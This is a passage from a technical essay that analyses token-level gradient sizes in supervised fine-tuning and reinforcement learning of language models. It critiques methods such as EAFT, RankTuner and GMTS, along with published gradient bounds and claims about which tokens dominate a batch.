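An invented example shows how the balance can tip. Take 1,000 positions, of which 800 have the confident distribution from the table and 200 have the five-token distribution. If the gold tokens are draws from the model distribution, about 24 of the confident positions are conflicts. The squared norms then add up to about 47 at the confident positions and 141 at the uncertain ones, so the uncertain fifth of the positions has three quarters of the total. Now let another writer supply the answers, and let that writer disagree with the model at 80 of the 800 confident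 positions. The confident positions now add up to about 155, more than the uncertain ones. The two groups are level when the model is confidently wrong at about 9% of the positions where it is confident. (Adding squared norms leaves out whether the gradients point in the same direction, which matters for the actual update.)

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* studied tokens that the model had generated itself, where large gradients at low entropy are rarest. They should be more common in SFT, because the training answers come from other writers. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model gave the tokens of its SFT dataset a probability of 71%, compared with 76% for tokens it had sampled itself. If these are plain averages and the sampling was unmodified, the 76% estimates the average collision probability, which is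 the average probability of a token drawn from π. The average squared gradient norm on the model's own samples was then about 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. If the dataset's positions had the same collision probability, the average there was 1 − 2 × 0.71 + 0.76 = 0.34, about 40% higher. This rough estimate suggests that a gap of five percentage points is not negligible, but it can't be used to determine how much of the extra gradient comes from confident conflicts.

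### The map of entropy and probability

Diao and colleagues asked why SFT often damages a model's general abilities (catastrophic forgetting), while reinforcement learning mostly preserves them. They plotted every training token by its entropy and gold probability, separately for SFT data and for answers the model had generated itself. The model's own tokens had either high probability or high entropy. The SFT data also contained a prominent cluster of confident conflicts. In the paper's example, the model would label a picture "ball", but the training answer labels it "truncated icosahedron".

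The model's own answers lack the cluster of low-entropy, low-probability tokens, as the arithmetic predicts. A token drawn from a low-entropy distribution is nearly always the most probable one, so low-probability tokens can be common at low-entropy positions only if they come from another source.

A second map shows the size of each token's gradient in the same plane. Under ordinary SFT, the gradients are largest on the low-probability side, including the corner where entropy is also low. This agrees with the formula for the norm, in which p matters most and the way the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens can add at most 41%. At high-entropy positions, the map shows small gradients only where the model still gave the gold token a fair share of the probability.

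Diao and colleagues ran a pilot experiment to test whether the conflicts cause the forgetting. They masked every token in the bottom 15% for both entropy and gold probability, and trained on the rest. They report that this nearly eliminated the forgetting on their tests, and conclude that conflicts are its main cause. The pilot is good evidence that training on these tokens contributes to forgetting. Testing whether they contribute more than an equal number of other low-probability tokens would require another run that masks uncertain tokens with equally low gold probability.

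### Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning

A mask throws training data away and needs two thresholds. For their main method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), Diao and colleagues multiply each token's loss by its entropy instead:

L = −Σ_t (H_t / log 20) · log p_t

They compute H_t from the 20 most probable tokens, and log 20, about 3.0, is the largest value it can take, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. At the five-token position the weight is 0.44, and at the confident position 0.06. If training treats the weight as a constant, the norm of the logit gradient falls from 0.95 to 0.42 when the third token is gold at the five-token position, and from 1.39 to 0.08 in the confident conflict. The order of the two has reversed. (The weight also shrinks the gradient where the model is confident and right, but that gradient was tiny to begin with.)

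The formula for EAFT's weight doesn't contain p, so the weight is low for both confident conflicts and confident successes. Treating them the same way does no harm, because only the conflicts have much gradient to suppress. On the EAFT paper's gradient map, the conflict corner fades almost to zero.

The losses during training followed the same pattern. On tokens with an entropy of at least 2 nats, EAFT reduced the loss about as fast as ordinary SFT did. On tokens below 0.5 nats, SFT drove the loss toward zero, while EAFT left it roughly unchanged. With EAFT, the model therefore learned the uncertain tokens but mostly kept its confident predictions where they disagreed with the training data.

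For the main experiments they used 19,000 mathematics answers with correct results, all written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. They trained for 10 epochs and averaged three evaluation runs. "General" below is the average of three tests: MMLU (knowledge questions in 57 subjects), IFEval (following checkable instructions) and CLUEWSC (working out what a Chinese pronoun refers to). The last two rows come from separate experiments with medical and tool-use data.

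| Model and training data | Target score before | After SFT | After EAFT | General change, SFT | General change, EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | −4.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | −6.3 | −3.6 |

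EAFT lost less general ability than SFT in all five cases, and learned the target task about as well in most of them. The tool-use scores are close, but the original model already scored 60.5, so SFT gained 0.9 points and EAFT only 0.3.

The headline comparison, −1.0 against −4.6, also depends heavily on one test. After SFT, Qwen3-4B scored 10.7 points lower on CLUEWSC, but only 0.6 lower on MMLU and 1.5 lower on IFEval. The three SFT scores average 76.8, not the 76.5 that the paper reports, so the average drop is closer to 4.3. EAFT scored 83.7 on CLUEWSC, against 74.5 for SFT and 85.2 for the original model. On the other two tests, the methods were within a point of each other. For each method, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best average over all the tests, which makes every score in the table somewhat optimistic.

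DFT, a rival method in the same experiments, poses a more serious problem for the explanation. It multiplies each token's loss by its gold probability, which is 0.01 in the confident conflict, so it suppresses this gradient even more strongly than EAFT does. If large gradients from conflicts were the main cause of forgetting, DFT ought to prevent it too. But its general scores fell by 3.0, 4.1 and 8.4 points on the three mathematics models, which is worse than ordinary SFT on two of them. Diao and colleagues say that methods based on probability alone risk amplifying the gradients of conflicts, but a weight of p shrinks them. DFT may cause separate harm by also suppressing uncertain tokens, so that it trains mostly on tokens to which the model already gives high probability. The comparison still shows that suppressing the conflicts' gradients isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

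### What masking removes

Versions of EAFT that squared or cubed the entropy weight, or used a smooth threshold, also preserved general ability better than SFT. Diao and colleagues also tested a hard threshold, masking the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The model forgot little, but its mathematics score was 65.60, below both EAFT's 69.27 and the original model's 68.3.

They take this to mean that confident conflicts contain signals the model needs to adapt, so training should reduce their influence without removing it. The experiment only partly supports this. Unlike the pilot's mask, this one selects tokens by entropy alone, so it also removes tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly. Those tokens have small gradients, but they may limit how much the other tokens change the model. The drop could come from removing either group.

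It does fit the training data. All the answers had correct results, so a conflict in them was probably rarely a mathematical mistake. More often, the larger model may have phrased a step or laid out a solution differently from how the smaller one would have. Some of those habits might be worth copying, and others are only differences of style.

The paper lists three limits. EAFT is unsuitable when training is meant to overturn a confident belief, such as an outdated fact, because it suppresses the updates that would do so. It aims to match SFT on the target task, not beat it, so a developer who cares only about that task may prefer SFT. It also assumes that the model's confidence is justified, so if the model assigns high confidence to something false, EAFT preserves the error.

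### Weights that use both quantities

The last of those limits points to a disagreement about what a confident conflict is. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) regard confident conflicts as critical failures that training should correct. In their example, an answer reads "The answer is, umm, essentially", followed by 5 or 6. A weight that grows with entropy emphasizes "umm", which is filler. A weight that grows as p falls emphasizes "essentially", although "basically" would also have worked. Training should focus on the number, where the model should be sure but may be wrong.

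Their method, RankTuner, compares two ranks. The first, R, is the place of the gold token when the program sorts the vocabulary from most to least probable. The second, E[R], is the average rank of a token drawn from the model distribution, which is 2.02 for the five-token position and 1.07 for the confident one. A gold token that ranks lower than expected gets a larger weight:

S = 2^(f(E[R]) − f(R)), with f(x) = 1 / log₂(x + 1)

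At the five-token position, S is 1.09 when the third token is gold. In the confident conflict, where the model predicted the top-ranked token but the gold token ranks second, S is 1.25. RankTuner therefore gives the conflict more weight than the uncertain token, while EAFT gives it far less.

In training, though, Yu and colleagues estimate the ranks from p and H, using the fact that a token of probability p can rank no lower than 1/p. This estimate is poor in a confident conflict, where a token with p = 0.01 ranks second but could rank as low as 100th by this bound. The resulting weight is about 6.2 for the conflict and 1.3 for the uncertain token. For mathematics data, they also multiply by p, which gives final weights of 0.06 and 0.27, compared with EAFT's 0.06 and 0.44. The two methods therefore suppress confident conflicts to a similar degree on mathematics data, although they are based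 on opposite views of those conflicts.

One test of the weights involved inserting noise tokens into training answers and checking which tokens each method weighted most. The top 10% of tokens under an entropy-based weight contained 55% of the noise, compared with 40% under a probability-based weight and 26% under RankTuner. RankTuner did clearly better than the other two, but a random 10% of tokens would have contained only 10% of the noise.

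The training results provide less evidence about whether combining the two quantities helps. After fine-tuning on 10,000 mathematics examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@1 of 68.6% on the MATH test with RankTuner, 53.9% with EAFT and 53.5% with SFT. But DFT, which uses p alone, reached 69.2%. On Qwen3-8B, RankTuner scored 72.4% and DFT 70.9%. In that experiment SFT lowered the model's score from 65.1% to 54.8%, and EAFT lowered it to 55.2%, so EAFT doesn't protect existing abilities on every model and dataset. Entropy did seem to help RankTuner, since removing the entropy term lowered pass@k on AIME 2024, a competition test, for every k tested.

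*PriFT* (2026) mentions another combination, IDFT, in its overview of token weights. IDFT uses a centered log-likelihood, and the natural form of such a statistic is log p + H, the log-probability of the gold token minus its average under the model distribution. Li and colleagues use the same expression as a signal for adjusting a model after SFT. The expression averages zero when the gold token is drawn from π, and it is positive when p is above e^(−H). Under a uniform distribution it is zero for every token, however small p is, and in the confident conflict it is −4.4. It therefore differs widely between the two low-probability cases, although their gold entries in g are nearly the same and their norms are within a factor of 1.41.

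## From logits to parameters

The formulas so far give the size of a token's gradient at the logits, but training changes the parameters. The fourth premise in the argument of Liu, Sun and colleagues is that a large logit gradient means a large parameter gradient. The chain rule connects the two:

∇_θ ℓ = Jᵀg

J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, with one row for each of the V logits and one column for each parameter. The entry for token v and parameter i is the rate at which the logit of v changes as parameter i increases. J changes from one position to the next, and it stretches some directions of g much more than others. Two tokens with equally long logit gradients can therefore have parameter gradients of different lengths.

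### Two routes into the network

The last step in the network computes the logits, z = Wh. Row v of the output matrix W is the d-dimensional output vector of token v, w_v, and the logit of v is the dot product of w_v with the hidden state h. Since the logits depend on both W and h, backpropagation uses g to compute the gradient for W directly and the gradients for earlier layers through h.

Raising the k-th entry of w_v changes only the logit of v, at a rate of h_k. The derivative of the loss with respect to that entry is therefore g_v h_k, and the gradient with respect to W is the matrix g hᵀ. A step against this gradient moves the gold token's output vector toward h and moves every other token's output vector away from h in proportion to that token's probability. The norm of the matrix is ‖g‖·‖h‖.

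The premise holds almost exactly on this route. The only other factor is the length of the hidden state, which varies little in most current models because they normalize the hidden state just before the output matrix. The condition in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* for using ‖g‖ in place of the full gradient norm also holds here. Each logit depends on a different row of W, so the derivatives of different logits with respect to W are orthogonal, and all have length ‖h‖.

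The other route leads through h into everything below the output matrix. The gradient with respect to h is Wᵀg, and putting in g = π − e_y gives

Wᵀg = Σ_v π(v) w_v − w_y

The gradient with respect to h is Wᵀg, the probability-weighted average of the output vectors minus the gold token's output vector. A step against it moves h toward the gold token's vector and away from the average. Backpropagation multiplies Wᵀg by further derivatives to get the gradient for each lower layer. If Wᵀg is zero, the token doesn't change any parameter below W, however large g is.

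When W and the lower layers have separate parameters, the squared norms add up:

‖∇_θ ℓ‖² = ‖g‖²·‖h‖² + ‖J_hᵀ Wᵀg‖²

Here J_h is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the lower parameters. The first term depends on g only through its length, while the second also depends on which tokens the model is choosing between.

### Similar tokens and unlike tokens

Suppose that a model with a two-dimensional hidden state has the output vectors (1, 0) for "gray", (0.99, 0.1) for "grey" and (0, 1) for "asleep". The text so far ends in "The cat is". In each row of the table, two of these tokens have all the probability. (The vectors and probabilities are invented for the example.)

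| Model distribution | Gold token | Entropy H | Norm of g | Norm of Wᵀg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gray 0.5, grey 0.5 | gray | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| gray 0.5, asleep 0.5 | gray | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| gray 0.97, grey 0.03 | grey | 0.13 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| gray 0.8, asleep 0.2 | gray | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The top two rows have the same entropy, gold probability and logit gradient norm. But the gradient that reaches the hidden state is 14 times as long when the alternatives are "gray" and "asleep" as when they are two spellings of one word. With the two spellings, the average output vector is (0.995, 0.05), almost the same as the vector for "gray", so the gradient barely moves h. The output matrix gets a full-sized gradient in both cases.

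The bottom two rows show that the token with the longer logit gradient can have the shorter gradient below the output matrix. The confident conflict over spelling has a logit gradient nearly five times as long as that of the mild uncertainty between "gray" and "asleep", but its gradient below the output matrix is only about a third as long. Such a conflict can't be arbitrarily extreme, because two tokens' logits can differ by at most ‖h‖ times the distance between their output vectors. To give "gray" a probability of 0.97 and "grey" 0.03, the model would need a hidden state of length 35 or more.

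If the gold token is a random draw from the model distribution, the average has a simple form:

E‖Wᵀg‖² = ½ Σ_u Σ_v π(u) π(v) ‖w_u − w_v‖²

The corresponding average for the logit gradient, 1 − Σ π(v)², is the sum of π(u)π(v) over all pairs of different tokens. For the gradient below the output matrix, each product is multiplied by a weight, half the squared distance between the two tokens' output vectors. If all output vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, every weight would be 1 and the two averages would be equal. In real models, tokens with similar uses tend to have similar output vectors, so the vectors do not meet this condition.

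The digits of an ID number are a plausible case. Wang, Bi and colleagues found that models spread their probability over about ten tokens there. The entropy is then about 2.3 nats and the norm of g is about 0.95, but digits are interchangeable in so many texts that their output vectors may well be close together.

### Two published bounds

Two papers try to prove that a low-probability token must have a large gradient inside the network. Yang and colleagues start from their bounds on the logit gradient and extend them to the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They assume that every layer's derivative matrix has a smallest singular value of at least some c > 0 and a largest of at most some d. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Leaving out the weight that reinforcement learning gives each token, their Proposition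 4.2 states that the gradient at any layer's activations satisfies

C_low · √(V/(V−1)) · (1 − p) ≤ ‖gradient‖ ≤ C_high · √2 · (1 − p)

where C_low is the product of the c's of all the layers above, and C_high is the product of the d's.

The upper bound is correct. Backpropagation multiplies g by a series of transposed matrices, and each multiplication can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of the matrix's largest singular value. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore has a small gradient at every layer, provided the d's are not too large.

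The proof of the lower bound has a gap at the output matrix W. It relies on the claim that multiplying a vector by a transposed matrix leaves it with at least its original length times the matrix's smallest singular value. This is true of square matrices, but Wᵀ maps V numbers to d numbers, and V is much larger than d. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden state of width 4,096, Wᵀ has a null space of at least 95,904 dimensions, and it sends every vector in that space to zero. Wᵀ has this null space even if W's smallest singular value is positive, as the assumption requires.

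A model with three tokens and a hidden state of width one gives a counterexample to the proposition. Its output vectors are 1, −1 and 0, and h is 0, so all three logits are 0 and each token has probability 1/3. If the third token is gold, the average output vector and the gold token's output vector are both 0, so Wᵀg = 0. But the only singular value of W is √2, which satisfies the assumption, so the proposition implies that the norm of Wᵀg is at least 1.15.

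The gradient is exactly zero only if the gold token's output vector happens to equal the weighted average, as it does here, but it can be close to zero whenever the likely tokens are similar, as with "gray" and "grey". The lower bound is therefore not guaranteed, although gradients may still grow with 1 − p in most ordinary cases.

Even without the gap, the bounds would not rank tokens by gradient size. Yang and colleagues treat everything except 1 − p as constant, but their result only limits the gradient to a range that widens with every layer. If each of 30 layers had singular values between 0.8 and 1.25, C_high would be about 650,000 times C_low. Two tokens with gold probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 differ in 1 − p by a factor of only nine, so the bounds allow either one to have the larger gradient.

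Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, prove a bound on the parameter gradient itself. (They are a different group from Liu, Sun and colleagues, and reach the opposite emphasis, since their method masks tokens with low gold probability.) Their theorem states that

‖∇_θ ℓ‖ ≥ γ · (1 − p)

if the smallest singular value of J is at least γ > 0. The proof has three steps. The norm of g is at least 1 − p, the parameter gradient is Jᵀg, and multiplying by Jᵀ shortens g by a factor of γ at worst. The last step is the one that fails for Wᵀ, but here it can be valid, because J has far more columns than rows. Jᵀ turns V numbers into billions, so it needn't send any direction to zero.

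Liu, Wu and colleagues assume the condition on J, but it always holds when training updates an output matrix W with its own parameters. The part of J for W multiplies the length of g by exactly ‖h‖, whatever g's direction, and further parameters can only add to the total length. So γ can be ‖h‖, and the norm of the parameter gradient is at least ‖h‖·(1 − p).

Some models, including the smaller Qwen3 models, tie their embeddings, which means they also use W to turn input tokens into vectors. If a token has already appeared in the text, the gradient for its row is the sum of an input contribution and an output contribution, which could partly cancel. If the gold token has not yet appeared, its row gets only the output contribution, of length (1 − p)·‖h‖, and the bound still holds.

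The bound fails when training leaves W frozen. The logits can then change only through h, which has d degrees of freedom, so J has rank at most d and its smallest singular value is zero. This is common in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained matrices and trains a pair of much smaller matrices beside each chosen one. Developers often attach these adapters only to the attention and feed-forward layers. An adapter on the output matrix would restore the bound. It adds BAh to the logits, up to a scale factor, where A and B are the small matrices. Since B has a row for every token, the gradient with respect to B is g(Ah)ᵀ, up to the same factor, and its norm is proportional to ‖g‖ as long as Ah is not zero.

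The theorem probably applies to the main experiments in *ProFit*, apart from the complication of tied embeddings, because the paper's conclusion describes the baseline as full-parameter SFT. A separate experiment compared LoRA, at ranks from 4 to 1,024, with full-parameter training. The paper doesn't specify whether the LoRA adapters included the output matrix, so the theorem may not cover that experiment.

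Liu, Wu and colleagues also claim more than they prove. They say the bound guarantees that tokens with lower probabilities "inevitably induce larger parameter gradients". But a lower bound on one token's gradient doesn't stop another token from having a larger gradient, and γ varies with the position. Ranking two tokens by gradient size also requires an upper bound, and the two tokens' ranges must not overlap.

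### The part that does not pass back through W

Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Lost in Backpropagation* that 95–99% of the logit gradient's norm lies in the null space of Wᵀ and so never reaches the hidden state. They measured this on 10,000 web documents for five model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3.

The lost and surviving components of the gradient are at right angles, so their squared norms add up, not their norms. If the lost component has 95% of the full gradient's norm, the surviving component has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, rather than 5%. If the lost component has 99%, the surviving one has 14% rather than 1%. Godey and Artzi also measured the cosine similarity between the full gradient and the surviving component, which for a projection equals the surviving share of the norm. Most of their values are between 0.1 and 0.3.

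Much of the lost length follows from the dimensions alone. A random subspace of 4,096 dimensions in a space of 128,000 would keep about 18% of the length of a typical vector, which is within the measured range. A better-chosen subspace could keep more, since fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of the gradient for Pythia-1B. The output matrices of trained models don't seem to favor those directions.

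Godey and Artzi also looked at individual tokens, using GPT-2 models and the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the gold token is "Wayne", the surviving gradient pushes up other spellings and fragments of "Wayne" almost as strongly as the token itself. It also pushes up "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit". For "May", it raises other months, but also "Might" and "Must", which relate to another meaning of the word, and for "1907", it raises nearby years. The gold token always has the largest coefficient. These results show the "gray" and "grey" effect in real models. Moving h toward one output vector raises the logits of all tokens with similar vectors, so changing h is a poor way to separate them.

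They conclude that the output matrix is a bottleneck that makes training inefficient. Their main evidence comes from eight models of about two billion parameters that share the same Transformer layer design, with a width of 4,096. In each model, they replaced the output matrix with a product of two thinner matrices to limit its rank, which ranged from 32 to 4,096 across the models. After 11 billion tokens of training, models with a higher rank consistently had a lower loss. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens.

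A second experiment used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. A Transformer of width 576 could in principle represent the solution for any vocabulary size, but with 131,072 symbols it failed to learn the language at every learning rate tested.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion. The null-space component adds nothing to the gradient that reaches h, but it is still part of g hᵀ, so it trains W. To test whether this matters, Murugan removed the component from the update of W in a small byte-level model and left the gradient to h unchanged. Validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the largest increase of any intervention on that model.

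Another objection is that a low-rank output matrix limits the predictions the model can make as well as the gradient that flows back. Murugan separated these effects by keeping the normal logits and the normal update of W and reducing only the rank of the gradient sent to the hidden state. The table shows how much each change raised the validation loss, averaged over five runs.

| Hidden width | Rank kept | Only the backward gradient limited | Output matrix itself limited |
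|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | +0.063 | +0.144 |
| 32 | 8 | +0.080 | +0.183 |
| 32 | 4 | +0.202 | +0.293 |
| 96 | 48 | +0.059 | +0.180 |

Limiting the backward gradient did harm, but limiting the output matrix always did more. In the wider model, the backward limit accounted for about a third of the increase. These experiments remove directions that normally reach the hidden state, so we can't infer from them whether training would improve if the missing directions reached it too. Murugan tried several additional ways to get the missing directions to the hidden state, and none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-tuned learning rate.

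His simpler explanation for the artificial language is that the model saw only about five independently drawn sequences per symbol at the largest vocabulary size. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each symbol at that size, but each sequence repeats a single symbol 64 times. In a related task with 128 training positions per symbol, a model reached 100% accuracy when the positions came from 128 separate draws and 27% when they came from two.

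Murugan's objections to the experimental design are convincing, but his own results leave the question open for large models because his largest model has only 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of those in the original experiment. A more basic reason not to call the missing component lost is that Wᵀg is the exact derivative of the loss with respect to h. The component in the null space represents changes to the logits that no small change in h could produce with the current W.

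How well ‖g‖ ranks tokens depends on which parameters fine-tuning updates. If it updates W, the ranking is right for that matrix, apart from differences in ‖h‖, but only approximate for the layers below. If W is frozen, the null-space component of g has no effect, and the norm of Wᵀg is more relevant. Computing that norm takes one extra matrix product with the output vectors and no backpropagation through the rest of the network.

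The approximation would do no harm if every token lost the same share of its gradient at the output matrix. Godey and Artzi's percentages are averages, so they don't show how much the share varies between tokens. In the "cat" example it varies by a factor of 14. Variation that large could easily reorder the low-probability tokens, whose logit gradients differ by little more than a factor of 1.41. It would not overturn Liu, Sun and colleagues' contrast between an uncertain position and one where the model is confident and right, because the logit gradients differ by a factor of 30 or more between those positions.

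### Measured parameter gradients

Two papers report direct measurements, which avoid the problems with the bounds. Yang and colleagues computed gradients over all the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M while training it on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles. They sorted the tokens into four groups by probability, from below 0.25 to above 0.75, and averaged the results over ten batches. The gradient norms were roughly proportional to 1 − p, so a token with probability 0.1 would have about nine times the gradient norm of a token with probability 0.9.

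This is good evidence for the premise in broad terms, and it supports the premise better than the accompanying proposition does. But averaging over four groups hides how much individual tokens depart from the pattern. The norm over all parameters also includes the output matrix, where the gradient is proportional to ‖g‖ by construction. If that matrix contributes a large part of the total, the total will follow 1 − p even if the gradients in the lower layers don't.

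In *GMTS*, Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) computed the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, using two answers that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had written to the same problem. On logarithmic scales, the gradient's norm rose almost in a straight line with the token's entropy, with a slope close to 1. The relation also held for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with 16 answers to each of ten problems per subject.

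Their explanation is a proposition about the logit gradient g. As the sampled token's probability approaches 1, the ratio of log ‖g‖ to log H approaches 1. This is true, but the ratio converges very slowly. If one other token has all the remaining probability, the ratio is 1.58 when that probability is 0.03, 1.36 when it is 0.001, and still 1.21 when it is one in a million. Entropy also shrinks more slowly than the gradient. It is about 3 times ‖g‖ in the first case and about 10 times ‖g‖ in the last. So entropy is not proportional to the gradient norm, even where the two rank tokens in nearly the same order.

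Lv and colleagues argue from the chain rule that tokens with higher entropy also tend to have larger parameter gradients. The chain rule doesn't imply this, as the two spellings of "gray" show. The evidence for it is their plots of the full gradient, which suggest that such cases are too uncommon to hide the overall trend in a model's own mathematics and code answers.

Entropy has another weakness in reinforcement learning. The algorithm multiplies the gradient of every token in an answer by a weight that depends on how the answer compares with other attempts at the same problem, so two tokens with equal entropy can have very different gradients if they come from different answers. GMTS corrects for this by multiplying each token's entropy by the size of the weight, then training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest products.

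On Qwen3-8B, this gave an average score of 56.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 54.2 for selection by entropy alone and 53.7 for training on all tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the corresponding scores were 49.8, 46.4 and 49.5, so most of the gain over selection by entropy alone came from avoiding its 3.1-point loss relative to training on all tokens. All runs used the same random seed, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

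The finding that parameter gradients grow roughly with 1 − p should also hold for SFT, at least for tokens like those in the experiment. For a given model and text, the gradient of a token's log-probability doesn't depend on whether the model or another writer chose the token. SFT uses this gradient with the opposite sign and gives every token a weight of 1, so it has none of the differences between answers that GMTS corrects for. The finding is least certain to hold for confident conflicts, which are rare in text that a model generates itself and so can have had little effect on the averages.

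The relation with entropy is less likely to carry over to SFT, because it depends on the gold token usually being one the model favors. That is more often true of text sampled from the model than of answers from another writer. On a plot like the one in *GMTS*, SFT data would probably show the same rising line, plus scattered low-entropy tokens far above it, where the model is confident in a token other than the gold one.

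## Which tokens dominate a batch

The fifth premise in Liu, Sun and colleagues' argument is that high-entropy tokens, which have large gradients, make up most of the sum of all the token gradients in a batch. But gradients are vectors, so the length of their sum depends on their directions as well as their lengths. Two gradients of length 1 have a sum of length 2 if they point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. Many small gradients that point in similar directions can therefore contribute more to the sum than a few large ones that point in different directions.

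### Three meanings of "dominate"

Let u_t be the gradient of token t's loss with respect to the parameters, G the sum of these gradients over the batch, and G_S their sum over a group of tokens S, such as the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The claim that S dominates the batch can mean at least three things.

The simplest is that the tokens in S have most of the total squared length:

norm share = Σ_{t in S} ‖u_t‖² / Σ_t ‖u_t‖²

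This ignores direction. The projection share measures how much of the batch gradient comes from S, counting only the part of G_S that points along G:

projection share = ⟨G_S, G⟩ / ‖G‖²

A small step −ηG lowers the batch's total loss by about η‖G‖² and the loss on the tokens in S by about η⟨G_S, G⟩. The projection share is therefore the fraction of the loss reduction that occurs on the tokens in S. If the batch is split into groups, their projection shares add up to 1, though a group can have a negative share if its gradient opposes the combined gradient of the others.

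In the third sense, S dominates a batch if training on S alone, with the other tokens left out of the loss, changes the model's behavior as training on the whole batch would. The changes can extend to the omitted tokens and new text, so two groups with equal projection shares can have quite different effects.

The norm share and the projection share can differ widely because of the number of pairs. The squared length of G is the sum of all the squared lengths plus the dot products between different tokens:

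‖G‖² = Σ_t ‖u_t‖² + Σ_{s≠t} ⟨u_s, u_t⟩

For 1,000 tokens, the first sum has 1,000 terms and the second has 999,000. If all the gradients had the same length, an average cosine of only 0.001 between them would make the two sums about equal.

### An example with 1,000 tokens

Suppose a batch has 800 easy tokens with a gold probability p of 0.99 and 200 hard tokens with a p of 0.4, and that each token's gradient has length 1 − p. Such a large majority of easy tokens is realistic, at least for text a model writes itself, since Lv and colleagues found that most tokens in such text have a probability close to 1.

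In a case chosen to favor the easy tokens, all 800 easy gradients point the same way, and the 200 hard gradients are at right angles to one another and to the easy gradients.

| | Easy tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each gradient | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the lengths | 8 | 120 |
| Sum of the squared lengths | 0.08 | 72 |
| Norm share | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Length of the group's combined gradient | 8 | 8.5 |
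| Projection share | 47% | 53% |

The easy tokens contribute little to the update by norm share but almost half of it by projection share. On new text, they can account for all of the update's effect. A step on the whole batch lowers the loss of a new easy token by about 0.08η if its gradient lies in the shared direction, but it doesn't change the loss of a new hard token whose gradient is orthogonal to every gradient in the batch.

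The balance also depends on batch size. The combined length of gradients that point the same way grows in proportion to their number, while that of gradients at right angles to each other grows with the square root of their number. In a batch of 10,000 tokens with the same proportions, the combined lengths would be 80 for the easy tokens and 27 for the rest, and the easy tokens would have 90% of the projection share.

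These directions are extreme, however. If the hard gradients had an average cosine of just 0.01 with one another, their combined length would rise from 8.5 to 14.7 and their projection share to 77%. Perfect agreement among the easy tokens' gradients is even less likely. In the output matrix, the dot product of two tokens' gradients is ⟨g, g′⟩⟨h, h′⟩, and confident predictions of different gold tokens have logit gradients nearly at right angles. If the easy tokens were 100 different words with eight occurrences each, and only gradients for the same word agreed, their combined length would be 0.8 rather than 8, and the hard tokens would have 99% of the projection share. Gradients in layers below the output matrix may agree more across words, so the true share is hard to estimate without measuring it.

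### The claim that easy tokens starve hard ones

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues nearly the opposite of the fifth premise. It claims that common, easy tokens, such as syntax and stock phrases, use up the gradient before the model can learn the rare tokens that determine whether its reasoning is correct. The paper calls this gradient starvation and recommends giving the easy tokens less weight.

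Shen and colleagues express the claim as an inequality, in which the average gradient norm of an easy token is much larger than that of a hard one. If easy tokens are those the model already predicts well, the inequality is backwards. An average doesn't depend on how common the tokens are, and in the example it is 0.01 for easy tokens and 0.6 for hard ones. Shen and colleagues also describe the loss on easy tokens as falling to near zero, where the gradient nearly vanishes too.

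The mistake also affects their remedy. They want weights that make the average weighted gradient norms of easy and hard tokens about equal. In the example, this would give each easy token 60 times the weight of a hard one, although they want easy tokens to have less weight than hard ones.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The easy tokens' gradient lengths could add up to more than the hard tokens', but only if there were over 60 easy tokens for every hard one. The claim could also hold for gradient directions, as in the example, or for the start of training, when the model hasn't yet learned the format of the answers. Tokens that will soon be easy still have large gradients then, and because they are common and similar to one another, they could well account for most of the early updates.

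The position paper reports no measurements of its own. It supports the inequality with citations, including one to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which describes a different process. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way the most frequent input features slow down the learning of the least frequent ones. The 2020 paper illustrates this with a small network that learns to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Once it classified the points correctly, their gradients became too small for it to learn anything more.

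Gradient starvation, in the original sense, happens because learned examples have small gradients. Something similar may happen in SFT: if a model can predict a token from a superficial cue, the token's gradient will soon be too small for the model to learn the deeper reason from it. But this is competition between features at the same token, and it doesn't show that easy tokens reduce the gradient from hard ones.

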